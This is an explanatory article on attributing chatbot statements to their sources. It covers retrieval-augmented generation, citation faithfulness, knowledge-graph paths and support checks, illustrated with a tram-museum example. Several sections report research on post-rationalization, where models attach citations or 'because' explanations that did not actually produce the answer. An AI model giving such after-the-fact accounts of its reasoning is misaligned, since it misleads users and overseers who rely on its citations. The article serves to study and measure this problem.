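# Tracing which knowledge a chatbot's response draws on

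## Where the content of a chatbot's answer can come from

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Many people use chatbots to find information over several turns, where a turn is one message from the user, the assistant or a tool. Researchers call this an information-seeking dialogue. The replies mix what the person has already said with facts new to them. Those facts may come from a web page the system has just fetched, from notes it keeps about the person, or from text the model learned from long before the conversation began. The reply reads much the same whichever source the facts came from.

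Attribution means assigning each statement in a reply to its source or sources. A statement here is the smallest part of a reply that can be true or false by itself, once a reader has filled in the pronouns and ellipses. Provenance is the record of where a statement's content came from, including any steps in between.

### How a chatbot writes a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model starts from, called its context, contains the operator's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the surrounding software has added, such as passages from a search, results from a tool and, in some products, stored notes about the user.

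Anything else in the reply has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and stores in those weights. *Beyond Pipelines* (2026), a study of language models in web research, contrasts it with the knowledge in documents and databases outside the model, which people can update without changing the weights. Parametric knowledge doesn't change after training, so if a museum has since changed its opening hours, the weights still hold the old ones.

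The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a collection and then gives the model the passages it found. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the two parts as a retriever, which identifies relevant documents, and a generator, typically a language model, which writes from them and often adds citations that point the reader to a source.

Systems differ widely in how much they retrieve. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) counted the links that came with each answer. The median, averaged over several sets of queries, was nine for Google's AI Overviews and zero for a GPT model that could use a search tool. Even AI Overviews drew on two pages or fewer in 15% of cases, mostly for short factual questions such as what the capital of South Korea is.

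A chatbot's answer does not always use the passages in its context. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews evidence that models often ignore passages that conflict with what they learned in training. In one result, altered passages swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change over time, even though people most need retrieval for changing facts, such as opening hours. Augenstein concludes that researchers still understand poorly how and when these systems use their context.

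### A worked example

In a constructed conversation, a parent writes, "I'm visiting with my six-year-old, who loves trams," and then asks what is open on Monday. The system runs a search and puts two passages into the context. Passage 1 lists the Tram Museum as open on Mondays, and passage 2 lists free entry for under-sevens. The chatbot replies, "The Tram Museum is open on Monday, and entry is free for your child. The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881." It cites passage 1 for the Monday opening and passage 2 for the free entry, but gives no citation for the sentence about 1881.

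| Statement | Where the content may have come from | What the user supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The Tram Museum is open on Monday | Passage 1, or the museum's hours as the model learned them in training | The day, and the interest in trams |
| Entry is free for the child | Passage 2 together with the child's age, or a general expectation from training that museums admit small children free | The child, and the age of six |
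| The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881 | Training, since neither passage mentions it | Only the topic |

*CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for evaluating citations, has annotators sort an answer's sentences by origin in a similar way. A sentence may restate the user's query, draw on the retrieved passages, follow from earlier sentences in the answer, or rest on the model's own knowledge. No sentence in the tram reply follows purely from earlier ones, but an added sentence saying that the parent need only pay for an adult ticket would.

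The free-entry statement shows that a sentence can need more than one source label. It needs the price rule from Passage 2, the child's age from the parent's message, and the inference that six is under seven, which neither source states. If the parent had mentioned the child's age last month instead of today, the age might have come from a stored note.

*CiteEval* assigns its "model" label by elimination, counting knowledge as the model's own only if an annotator cannot find it in, or reasonably infer it from, the query, the passages or the rest of the answer. That works well enough for the 1881 sentence, which is true. Siemens & Halske opened the line in the Berlin suburb of Lichterfelde in May 1881. Elimination is less conclusive for the Monday statement. The museum's hours may be in the model's weights as well as in passage 1, and an annotator would choose "retrieval" whichever source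 the model had used, so labels of this kind record where the content *could* have come from.

### Given and new information

The last column of the table lists the user's words that each new fact connects to. In the 1970s, psychologists of language developed a good account of such connections in conversations between people.

*Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) divides the information in an ordinary sentence into two kinds. Given information is what the speaker believes the listener already knows and accepts, and new information is what the speaker believes the listener does not yet know. In "It was Percival who piqued the professor", the given information is that somebody piqued the professor, and the new information is that the somebody was Percival. The given-new contract is the tacit agreement that speakers will arrange their sentences this way and that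 listeners will interpret them accordingly. A listener separates the given part from the new, searches memory for something that matches the given part (its antecedent), and then attaches the new part to that antecedent.

Often memory holds no direct match, and the listener has to infer one, which Clark and Haviland call bridging. Someone who reads "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car. The beer was warm" has to assume that the supplies included beer. Haviland and Clark (1974), in *What's new?*, measured how long this takes. Sixteen people read 68 such pairs and pressed a button once they felt they had understood the second sentence. They took an average of 835 milliseconds when the first sentence supplied a direct antecedent and 1,016 when they had to build a bridge. The repeated word "beer" might have explained the difference, so the experimenters tried openings like "Horace was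 especially fond of beer", which contain the word but don't indicate that any beer is present. A gap of about 140 milliseconds remained.

Bridges vary in how much the listener must assume. In *Bridging*, Clark gives the example of someone who looks into a room. If the speaker then mentions "the ceiling", the listener has to assume almost nothing, because every room has one. "The windows" requires a larger assumption, because a room probably has windows but might not. "The chandeliers" requires the largest, because the listener wouldn't have thought of them before they were mentioned. In principle a listener could keep adding assumptions forever, but Clark proposes that people stop at the shortest bridge that makes sense of what the speaker said.

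In the tram reply, "your child" refers to the child in the parent's first message, and the new information is that this child gets in free. The museum's rule for children under seven applies by inference, since the child is six. Connecting the museum itself to the conversation takes more inference, because the parent never asked about museums and has to see that a tram museum suits a child who loves trams. The 1881 sentence has the weakest connection to the parent's message, and the parent can only suppose that the chatbot added it because trams had come up.

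A new fact is linked to the user's utterance by the words it refers back to, called the antecedent, and, when the match is indirect, by the inference that connects those words to the fact. A reply could show this link by saying, "Entry is free for your child, since you said they're six and the museum admits children under seven for free."

This account is hard to apply to chatbots because Clark's stopping rule relies on a human speaker having a particular bridge in mind and expecting the listener to find it. The parent will build a bridge from trams to the Tram Museum regardless of what happened inside the model. The connection will feel equally natural whether the child's love of trams steered the reply or the museum was simply the first search result for places open on Monday and the reply would have named it to anyone.

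### Support, faithfulness and post-rationalization

Citations name a source, but in systems that write them along with the answer, the citation marker is more text from the same model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* calls it a critical, unverified assumption that the cited document had a causal influence on the statement. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) describe a citation as a claim both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it.

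The first of these claims is support, also called citation correctness: the cited source says what the statement says. For the two together, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, introduced the term citation faithfulness. A citation that ties a statement to a document is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the system retrieved as context.
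2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the model's writing of the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from the model's weights and the model then attached a document that agreed with it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The researchers call this post-rationalization, and their experiment on one commercial model suggested that it is common. A post-rationalized citation can also be wrong, as when the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader who checks the cited document will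 catch the wrong citation, but can't tell a correct post-rationalized citation from a faithful one because they look identical on the page.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes a mechanism in which the model writes an answer from prior knowledge, then searches the passages for one that matches and cites it. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Wallat and colleagues class the resulting citations as unfaithful from the start.

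For a single, easily checked fact, support is most of what a reader needs. If passage 1 does state that the museum opens on Mondays, the parent can take the family, however the model produced its answer. Faithfulness starts to matter when the source changes. If the museum starts closing on Mondays and the passage is updated, a model that took the hours from the passage should change its answer, while a model that answered from its weights may still write "open". Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where the documents are too complex for a reader to check support easily, so the reader relies on the citation instead.

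To measure how often answers come from the weights, Abbas and colleagues replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one, asked the question again, and counted a claim as parametric if the model still gave the original value. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify were parametric. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the parametric claims carried a citation, about the same share as claims that came from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from the passages or the weights.

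They also found that a model can learn a fact in training and still not use it in an answer. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the right value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but when given the altered passage, it gave that passage's value for 191 of them. So even if the Tram Museum's hours were in the training data, the reply may have come from somewhere else.

### Corroborating and contributing sources

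Two research communities use the word "attribution" for different things, which causes part of the confusion. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two meanings. A corroborating source agrees with the statement because it contains the same words, a paraphrase of them, or something from which the statement follows. The same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it. An encyclopedia article published yesterday can corroborate the 1881 sentence.

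A contributing source is one that helped to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues define this counterfactually for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. On one version of their test, a training document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would output "at least 3,000 kilometres". If the other model would output "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because the content is unchanged. In an appendix, they extend the idea to text in the context, comparing the answer with what the model would have written without that text.

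The distinction between the two kinds of source is most useful when the model makes a mistake. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a method for finding contributing sources in the context, considers a model that misreads a fact. Suppose passage 2 had offered free entry to under-sixes, and the reply had still told the parent of a six-year-old that entry was free. A search for corroborating sources would find nothing, but a search for contributing sources could lead the parent to passage 2, where the error would be obvious. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one to a source in the context that both corroborates the statement and contributed to it, so a citation to passage 2 would still not be faithful, because the passage doesn't corroborate the statement.

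Researchers working on explaining models faced a version of this problem before chatbots began citing web pages. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, because the judge will act on it.

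Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. If the parent asks why the chatbot brought up 1881 and it answers "because your child loves trams", the answer may be right, but its plausibility is not evidence that it is. Judging faithfulness requires tests on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to pass such tests perfectly, and they called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

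## Recording sources while the response is being written

Anyone building a chatbot that can account for its statements has to decide early when the system will record their sources. It can choose a source before writing and record the choice, write the citation along with the sentence, or search for sources after finishing the answer. The decision is hard to undo, because a system that kept no record while writing can only reconstruct one later.

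*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, sorts methods that use outside evidence by when they fetch it. It finds that 58% search before writing, 18% search afterwards, and 4% search while writing. The other 20% are given their evidence as part of the task, as in summarization. A system that searches before writing can still wait until the answer is written to work out which passage to cite.

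### Three ways to attach a citation

In the simplest arrangement, generate-then-retrieve, the model answers from its weights and a second step searches for passages that agree with the answer. The chatbot in the tram example would write "The Tram Museum is open on Monday" from what it learned in training, and the software would then find and attach a page with the museum's hours. The model wrote the answer without that page, so the page cannot have influenced the answer.

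In retrieve-then-generate, the model reads the retrieved passages and writes an answer without citations. A separate step then looks for a document to match each statement. Here the model may well have used passage 1, and the matching step may well pick it. But that step only compares texts, so it would return the same passage even if the model had ignored it. In the version that Wallat and colleagues describe, the matching step runs a new search, so it may even return a document that was never in the context.

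Wallat and colleagues call both arrangements "unfaithful to the model by design", because neither kind of citation reflects how the model arrived at its answer. This is true of generate-then-retrieve but a little strong for retrieve-then-generate, where some citations will happen to name the passage the model used, although nobody can tell which ones.

*C$^2$-Cite* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to cite, describes methods that trace a finished answer's sources through the model's internal signals instead of by matching text. These signals include attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The methods need a second pass, which takes more computing time. But they examine the computation that produced the answer, so the objection to text matching is not a reason to reject them.

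The third arrangement is to have the model write citations inline while the passages are in its context. These citations can be faithful, but nothing guarantees that they are. *C$^2$-Cite* adds that prompt-based citation also depends on how precisely the model follows the prompt's format. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a commercial model that predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. They found signs of post-rationalization even though the list of citable documents was fixed in advance. More recently, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* estimated that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

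Citing after drafting does well on measures other than faithfulness that builders care about. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four inline methods with four that add or check citations after drafting, nearly all using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored the citations against each dataset's reference citations. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the most elaborate after-the-fact method covered 75% of the reference citations, while its inline counterpart covered 37%. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, inline citing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered fewer of the reference citations (27% against 74%). Retrieval mattered more than timing, and adding it raised inline accuracy on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

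Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the response is written for high-stakes uses, including healthcare and law, the same fields where Wallat and colleagues most want faithful citations. The two positions are compatible, because Saxena and colleagues never measured whether the model had used the sources it cited. Wide coverage helps a lawyer who will open every source, but one who won't needs to know that the answer came from the cited sources, and citations matched to the text afterwards can't show that.

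### Choosing the fact before the sentence

Dialogue researchers began working on another approach before today's chatbots existed. The system chooses a fact, records it, and then writes a reply that is supposed to use it. Because the record comes first, the system cannot have invented it to fit the reply's wording, though it can still ignore the fact when writing the reply.

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected conversations of this kind between people. One person, the apprentice, chatted freely, while the other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages that a search engine had fetched for the opening topic and the last two turns. Before writing each reply, the wizard clicked on one sentence or on "no sentence used". In the resulting 22,311 dialogues, every wizard turn has a source label that its writer recorded at the time. A label may not show where the reply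 came from, however, because wizards were asked to click on the sentence most relevant to the response they wanted to make. A wizard who already had a reply in mind could pick a sentence to fit it.

Predicting which sentence the wizard chose became a standard task called knowledge selection. The best model of 2018 picked the wizard's sentence 25.5% of the time on topics seen in training, compared with 2.7% for random guessing. Some of the misses were probably reasonable, since several sentences can suit the same turn. The two-stage version of the system chose a sentence, then wrote from it. In training, Dinan and colleagues sometimes hid the knowledge from the writing model so that it would write better replies when the selection was wrong. As a side effect, this also trained the model to write replies that don't depend on the chosen sentence.

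A large language model can write a reply without explicitly choosing its sources. The prompt in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* (2024) gives a model candidate sentences from Wikipedia, lets it use any subset or none, and requests only the reply. Any selection the model makes therefore goes unrecorded, unlike the wizard's click. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) still lists knowledge selection among the primary challenges. A builder can get the record back by asking for the chosen sentences first and passing only those to a second call that writes the reply. The second call can't draw on the rejected sentences, though it can still draw on the model's weights.

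*Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) presents a system with a similar division of work, called Knowledge to Response (K2R). A knowledge model reads the conversation and writes a short piece of knowledge. A response model then reads both and writes the reply. When someone asks when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game, the knowledge model supplies "2014" and the response model turns it into a full sentence. Expert annotators who judged 100 turns found invented facts in 7% of K2R's replies, compared with 16% for a retrieval model that wrote in one step. However, they rated 53% of K2R's replies engaging, compared with 66% of the retrieval model's.

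K2R's record is weaker than the wizard's in one respect. Anyone can look up the wizard's sentence in Wikipedia, but a model writes K2R's knowledge, sometimes after reading retrieved passages, so someone still has to trace where that text came from.

A model can avoid the problem by committing to a database entry before it words its response. Faille, Brabant and colleagues (2024), in *Question Generation in Knowledge-Driven Dialog*, built a model that generates questions to quiz the user about a topic. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and take the form of triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Afghanistan, capital, Kabul). The model writes the triple first and then the question, in one continuous output.

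They tested it on 37,056 dialogues, made up of 10,753 originals and versions of them with distracting facts mixed in. With the fullest version of the conversation as input, 97% of the predicted triples were relevant, meaning they came from the facts supplied for that dialogue and had not already come up. Only 42% were the exact triple behind the original next question, but a quiz can continue in many ways. A model that wrote only the question did about equally well. The fact-first model scored 0.52 for overlap with reference questions, and the question-only model scored 0.50. Five annotators judged 300 dialogues and found the fact-first questions fluent in 91% of cases (93% for question-only), free of repetition in 84% (87%), and coherent with the conversation in 67% (65%). Stating the fact first therefore did little harm to quality, although it makes each output longer and slower to produce.

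Faille and colleagues trained one variant without the supplied facts. It still produced triples in the correct form, but more than 90% of them were wrong. One gave Paris as the birthplace of Nicolas Louis de Lacaille, a claim that is not in Wikidata. Most of the wrong triples recombined real names and real relations. A log entry that looks like a database fact may therefore not be in the database, so the system should look up each triple before storing it as a source.

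Faille and colleagues call the predicted triple a strong indicator of why the model generated its question. They showed that the triple and the question usually match, but they did not test whether changing the triple would change the question.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

A database of triples forms a network, called a knowledge graph, in which the subjects and objects (the entities) are points and the relations are the lines between them. One triple connects two entities. A chain of triples can connect something the user mentioned to something new in the reply, and the system can save that chain as its explanation. For the parent's conversation, with a small graph of local attractions, it would work like this:

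1. The system finds an entity from the graph in the parent's message: *trams*.
2. It follows a relation from that entity, *main subject of*, and arrives at the *Tram Museum*.
3. It follows a second relation, *open on*, and arrives at *Monday*, the day the parent asked about.
4. It stores the path and writes the reply from it.

The path translates almost directly into a sentence: "Because you mentioned that your child loves trams, I looked at the Tram Museum, and it's open on Monday." The first relation justifies the "because", and the second supplies the new fact.

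Most of this research uses the dataset that Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) collected in *OpenDialKG*. Two people chatted about films, books, sport or music. One started the conversation with a given entity. The other saw a list of facts one or two relations away from that entity, chose the most natural ones, and wrote a reply using them. New facts then appeared for the entities just mentioned, for use in the next reply. The dataset has 15,673 dialogues with about 91,000 turns, linked to a graph of 1.2 million facts and about 100,000 entities.

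Their model, DialKG Walker, learned to take such walks. It reads the conversation, gives each relation a weight, moves to a neighbouring entity, and ranks the entities where the walk could end. Its first choice was right 13.2% of the time, against 3.1% for a standard sequence model. After a remark that a footballer had won the Bravo Award, the human path led to the player's position, forward, while the model's top path led to Lionel Messi, another winner. Both are sensible continuations, which is one reason the scores were low. DialKG Walker produced entities and paths but no sentences, so its results don't show whether a path affects a reply's wording.

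Tuan, Beygi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems*, added the sentences. Their system, DiffKG, first predicts a sequence of relations from the conversation and then applies them to the graph one at a time. Each step is a calculation:

next = M_tᵀ (M_h e ⊙ M_r r), rescaled to a length of about one

*e* marks the current entity, and *r* holds the predicted weights for the relations. The tables M_h, M_r and M_t have one row per triple and record its subject, relation and object. M_h e selects the triples that start from the current entity, and M_r r selects those with the predicted relation. ⊙ multiplies the two row by row, which keeps only the triples that meet both conditions, and M_tᵀ maps these triples to their objects. If *e* marks trams and *r* puts its weight on *main subject of*, the result marks the Tram Museum. An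 extra relation links each entity to itself, so the system can take fewer steps when fewer are enough. The system then adds the highest-scoring entities to the conversation as input, and the same language model writes the reply.

DiffKG ranked the human path first in 26.8% of cases. When a speaker asked about the footballer Toni Kroos, the model followed the relation *player statistics* to the German national team and replied that Kroos plays for that team.

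Huang (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Conversational Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs*, tested GPT-4 on OpenDialKG with three prompts. It reached the same entity as the human 12% to 15% of the time, and followed the human's path less often than that. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with an added component trained to choose paths reached the right entity in 36.4% of cases and took the right path in 16.6%. In more than half of the cases where it reached the right entity, then, it had taken a different path from the person. Anyone who saw only the entity and worked out a likely path afterwards would often have recorded the wrong one. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

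By 2025, systems had mostly moved from predicting walks to fetching triples and giving them to a language model. The system in *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Knowledge Augmentation* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2025) first rewrites the conversation to replace pronouns with names. It then finds the entities in the latest message, collects every triple that contains one of them, and uses a fine-tuned Llama 3 model to rank the triples by relevance. The highest-ranked triples go to the language model that writes the reply. When asked about films with Diane Lane, for example, the system retrieves the fact that she was in the cast of *Nights in Rodanthe* and can name the film. Every retrieved triple contains an entity from the user's rewritten message, so no extra step is needed to connect it to the user's words. Chen and colleagues report more accurate replies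 than earlier graph-based methods produced, but they checked the facts in each reply, not whether those facts came from a particular triple.

### Bridging to a new topic

Sometimes a chatbot brings up something the user did not ask about, such as the first electric tram line. In *OTTers*, Sevegnani, Howcroft and colleagues (2021) studied how people make such changes of subject. They gave crowdworkers another speaker's remark and a target topic, and asked for a short, smooth transition between them. In one case, the speaker liked seafood and the target topic was having no self-control around candy. The worker wrote, "Since you like seafood, is Swedish fish a candy that you might enjoy?" The path of topics runs from seafood through Swedish fish to candy.

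Two of the researchers each classified the same 100 transitions and then settled their disagreements. They found that 79% built a bridge of this kind, while 5% acknowledged the first topic and moved on. People find the "since you" construction natural. It also reads as a reason, but in *OTTers* it was a post-rationalization, as everyone involved knew. The researchers had assigned the candy topic in advance, and the worker then connected it to seafood through the name "Swedish fish".

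A chatbot can do the same thing without anyone knowing. Even if the system chose the Tram Museum only because it was the top search result for Monday, it could then look for a path from the museum back to the parent's words, find trams, and write the same "because you mentioned" sentence. Such paths are easy to find. To choose topic pairs, Sevegnani and colleagues accepted entities up to 19 relations apart, and a chain that long can connect things with very little in common. A system should therefore offer a "because" sentence only when it recorded the path before choosing the content, and it should store the time of each step so that someone can check the order.

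### Does the recorded fact drive the wording?

Recording the fact first ensures that it precedes the reply, but doesn't show that the reply used it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if a source is faithful, altering the relevant information in it should lead the model either to change its statement or to reach the same one by another route, such as other evidence or its own memory. This is easy to test in fact-first systems because the fact sits in a separate slot that an experimenter can overwrite.

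In a conversation about huskies, Adolphs and colleagues replaced the knowledge K2R had predicted with an invented claim that companies like Starbucks use the dogs to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The reply became "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks." For the Dallas Cowboys question, they replaced "2014" with "good chance next week", and the model answered that it didn't know when the team had last won a playoff game but that there was a good chance next week. Only the knowledge changed, so it must have caused the difference in the replies. The absurdity of the claims strengthens the evidence, since the model is unlikely to have picked them up in training. But these are hand-picked examples, and the researchers did not count how often a swap worked.

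On a set of real search questions, 24% of K2R's replies did not contain the answer that the knowledge model had supplied. Widening the response model's search from 3 candidate replies to 30, and sending the first one that contained the answer, cut the omissions to about 3%. With this filter, the recorded knowledge helps decide which reply the user sees, whether or not the response model used it to generate the candidates.

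Another variant had a setting from 0 to 10 that specified how far the response model should rely on the knowledge. A word-overlap score between knowledge and reply was 37.9% even when the model could ignore the knowledge altogether, and it rose to 66.8% at the highest setting. Two texts about the same topic share many words anyway, so overlap alone is weak evidence that one produced the other.

A reply can also follow its plan but add details that aren't in it. In a role-playing game, Adolphs and colleagues gave K2R the single word "truck" as the knowledge for a farmer's answer to "How are you today?" The farmer replied that feeding the family had been hard "with the truck not running". The recorded knowledge accounts for the truck, but not for its breakdown or the difficulty of feeding the family.

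Systems that follow paths go wrong in similar ways. Tuan and colleagues report a conversation in which someone asked about the film-maker Don Hall. DiffKG found a correct path to *The Princess and the Frog*, but replied that Hall had written *The Little Dolls*. A user who saw only the path would have trusted the reply more than it deserved. On yes-or-no questions about a driver's calendar, routes and weather, DiffKG and the same language model without access to the database both answered 70.6% correctly. They may have been right on different questions, but the scores don't show that the paths helped. The free-entry statement in the tram example is similar to these questions, because the system has to check whether six is under seven and no stored relation does that.

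In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) measured how common such departures were. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write OpenDialKG replies from the conversation and the chosen triples, and had three annotators judge each of 1,500 replies. When the model always took the most probable next token, about 21% of the replies contained something the facts did not support. When it picked at random among the 20 most probable tokens, about 40% did. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, the model was given facts about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and credited Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, both by H. G. Wells.

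Some of this may come from the people whose conversations the model learned from. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the replies in OpenDialKG mention entities that appear neither in the conversation nor among the immediate neighbours in the graph. The workers had chosen a path and then talked about other things as well, and a model trained on their replies learns to do the same.

Neural Path Hunter repairs the reply after it is written. It flags suspicious names, blanks them out, and searches the graph near the conversation's topic for replacements. It changed the two Wells novels to *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. This differs from attaching a citation afterwards because the graph supplies the new names that the user reads, so it is their true source. The repair doesn't change where the rest of the sentence came from.

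The same comparison is useful even in a system that makes no repairs. If the tram chatbot checks its finished reply against the stored path, the museum and its Monday opening match. The sentence about 1881 matches nothing in the path, so the log can mark it as unplanned instead of attributing it to the path along with the rest of the reply.

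## Checking whether the cited source supports each statement

A support check compares a statement with the text of its source and asks whether the source says the same thing. It needs only the finished reply, the cited passages and the earlier turns of the conversation, so an outsider can run one on a commercial chatbot without access to the model or its logs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the reply into statements.
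2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense on its own, replacing pronouns and filling in whatever the dialogue leaves implicit.
3. Sort the statements by origin, to find the ones that a passage could support.
4. Compare each of those with the source it cites.

### Splitting the reply and filling the gaps

Many evaluations skip the first step and treat every sentence as one statement. The first sentence of the tram reply, however, contains two statements, one from each passage. An evaluator who compares the whole sentence with passage 1 will find the Monday opening but not the free entry, and will have to mark the citation as only partly right.

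*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) works out the second step in detail. In its main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old." To check that against a source, a reader needs to know who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" isn't enough, because he was 25 for only one year of his life. The full version says that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. Linguists call such a paraphrase an explicature. It is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, but a reader can understand it without the conversation.

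The tram reply has a similar gap. "Open on Monday" could mean Mondays in general or the Monday of the visit. Passage 1 supports the general claim, but if that Monday is a public holiday, a list of ordinary opening hours isn't enough to support the specific one.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether a reply was understandable before showing them the source. They found this order crucial for keeping annotators strict. People are used to cooperating in conversation, so they may forgive a vague sentence once they have read the source and can work out what the sentence must mean. A program that rewrites statements should probably also do so before it is given the source. If it were given passage 2 first, it might expand "your child" into "your child, who is under seven", and the statement would then pass the comparison whatever the child's age.

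### Sorting statements by origin

*CiteEval* sorts statements by four origins: user, retrieval, response and parametric. Annotators rate citations only for retrieval statements. They mark the others "not applicable" because none of the retrieved passages would be the right source to cite.

Three annotators sorted the statements in 1,200 replies by source, and their agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attributed 87.0% of the statements to retrieval, 9.3% to earlier parts of the response, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user. The user's share is tiny partly because each reply answered a single question, which gave the model little user information to repeat. It would presumably be larger in a long conversation where the user has mentioned personal details.

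A language model can do this sorting fairly well. *CiteEval*'s automatic version had an F1 score of 0.957 for deciding whether a statement needs a citation. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. The model receives all the statements together so that it can tell what pronouns refer to, but without their citation markers, which would push it towards the retrieval label.

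One label per statement can be too coarse, as the free-entry statement showed. *Is a Knowledge-based Response Engaging?* (Kodama, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2023) uses smaller units. Annotators read Japanese conversations in which one person recommends a film to another, and labeled the source of each noun, verb and adjective in the recommender's messages, along with its modifiers. In "The action scenes are spectacular!", "action scenes" is database-derived because the recommender had a fact sheet giving the genre, and "spectacular" is speaker-derived because it is the recommender's own opinion. Of 261,825 such items, 71% came from the database and 22% from the speaker. The rest included greetings.

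"Speaker" here means the person answering, so for a chatbot the nearest equivalent is parametric knowledge. The scheme has no label for what the other person said. In "Entry is free for your child", "free" would be database-derived, but "your child" would need a third label, user-derived.

Kodama and colleagues also trained a classifier to assign the labels from a reply and its fact sheet. Its F1 was 0.95 for database-derived items and 0.83 for speaker-derived ones, so a builder could automate this finer sorting, though with more errors on speaker-derived items. The classifier labeled 27% of people's items as drawn from their own knowledge and opinions, compared with 11% for a model trained on their conversations. Raters preferred talking to people who added something of their own, scoring those messages 3.31 out of 5 and the rest 3.07. A chatbot tuned to be engaging may therefore produce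 more sentences that, like the one about 1881, have no passage supporting them.

### The "according to" test

For the comparison itself, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence *s*, said in a conversation *c*, meets the standard if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies a source *P* along with the sentence.
2. A reader who has seen the conversation can understand *s*.
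3. The explicature of *s* is a declarative sentence that stands on its own.
4. An ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, …" with the explicature filled in.

The third condition excludes questions, such as "Have you heard that album?" The fourth allows some reasoning. A source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, if the listener can add the times and knows which films make up the trilogy. Listeners differ in what they know and in how strict they are, so Rashkin and colleagues asked five annotators to judge each example. Under the researchers' instructions, a reply that changes even a slight detail of the source, or phrases it misleadingly, is not fully attributable.

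A statement passes this test if the cited source supports it, even if the source is wrong. For example, if passage 1 gives the wrong opening day and the chatbot repeats it, the statement passes. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to separate checks.

### Support that depends on the user's words

Passage 2 alone doesn't support the statement "According to passage 2, entry is free for your child", because the child's age is in the parent's message. A checker that reads only the passage will therefore reject the statement, even though it is true and properly sourced.

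One way to repair this is to put the age into the rewritten statement, so that it reads "Entry to the Tram Museum is free for the parent's six-year-old child," which follows from passage 2. The other is to treat the parent's message as a second source and check the statement against both.

The second repair catches more errors. If the chatbot had written "free for your five-year-old", passage 2 would also support that, and only a comparison with the parent's message would expose the wrong age. Listing the message as a source also records that the conclusion depends on it, which matters if the parent later says the child has just turned seven. AIS already allows several sources and reasoning across them, although it defines sources as coming from an outside collection such as the web.

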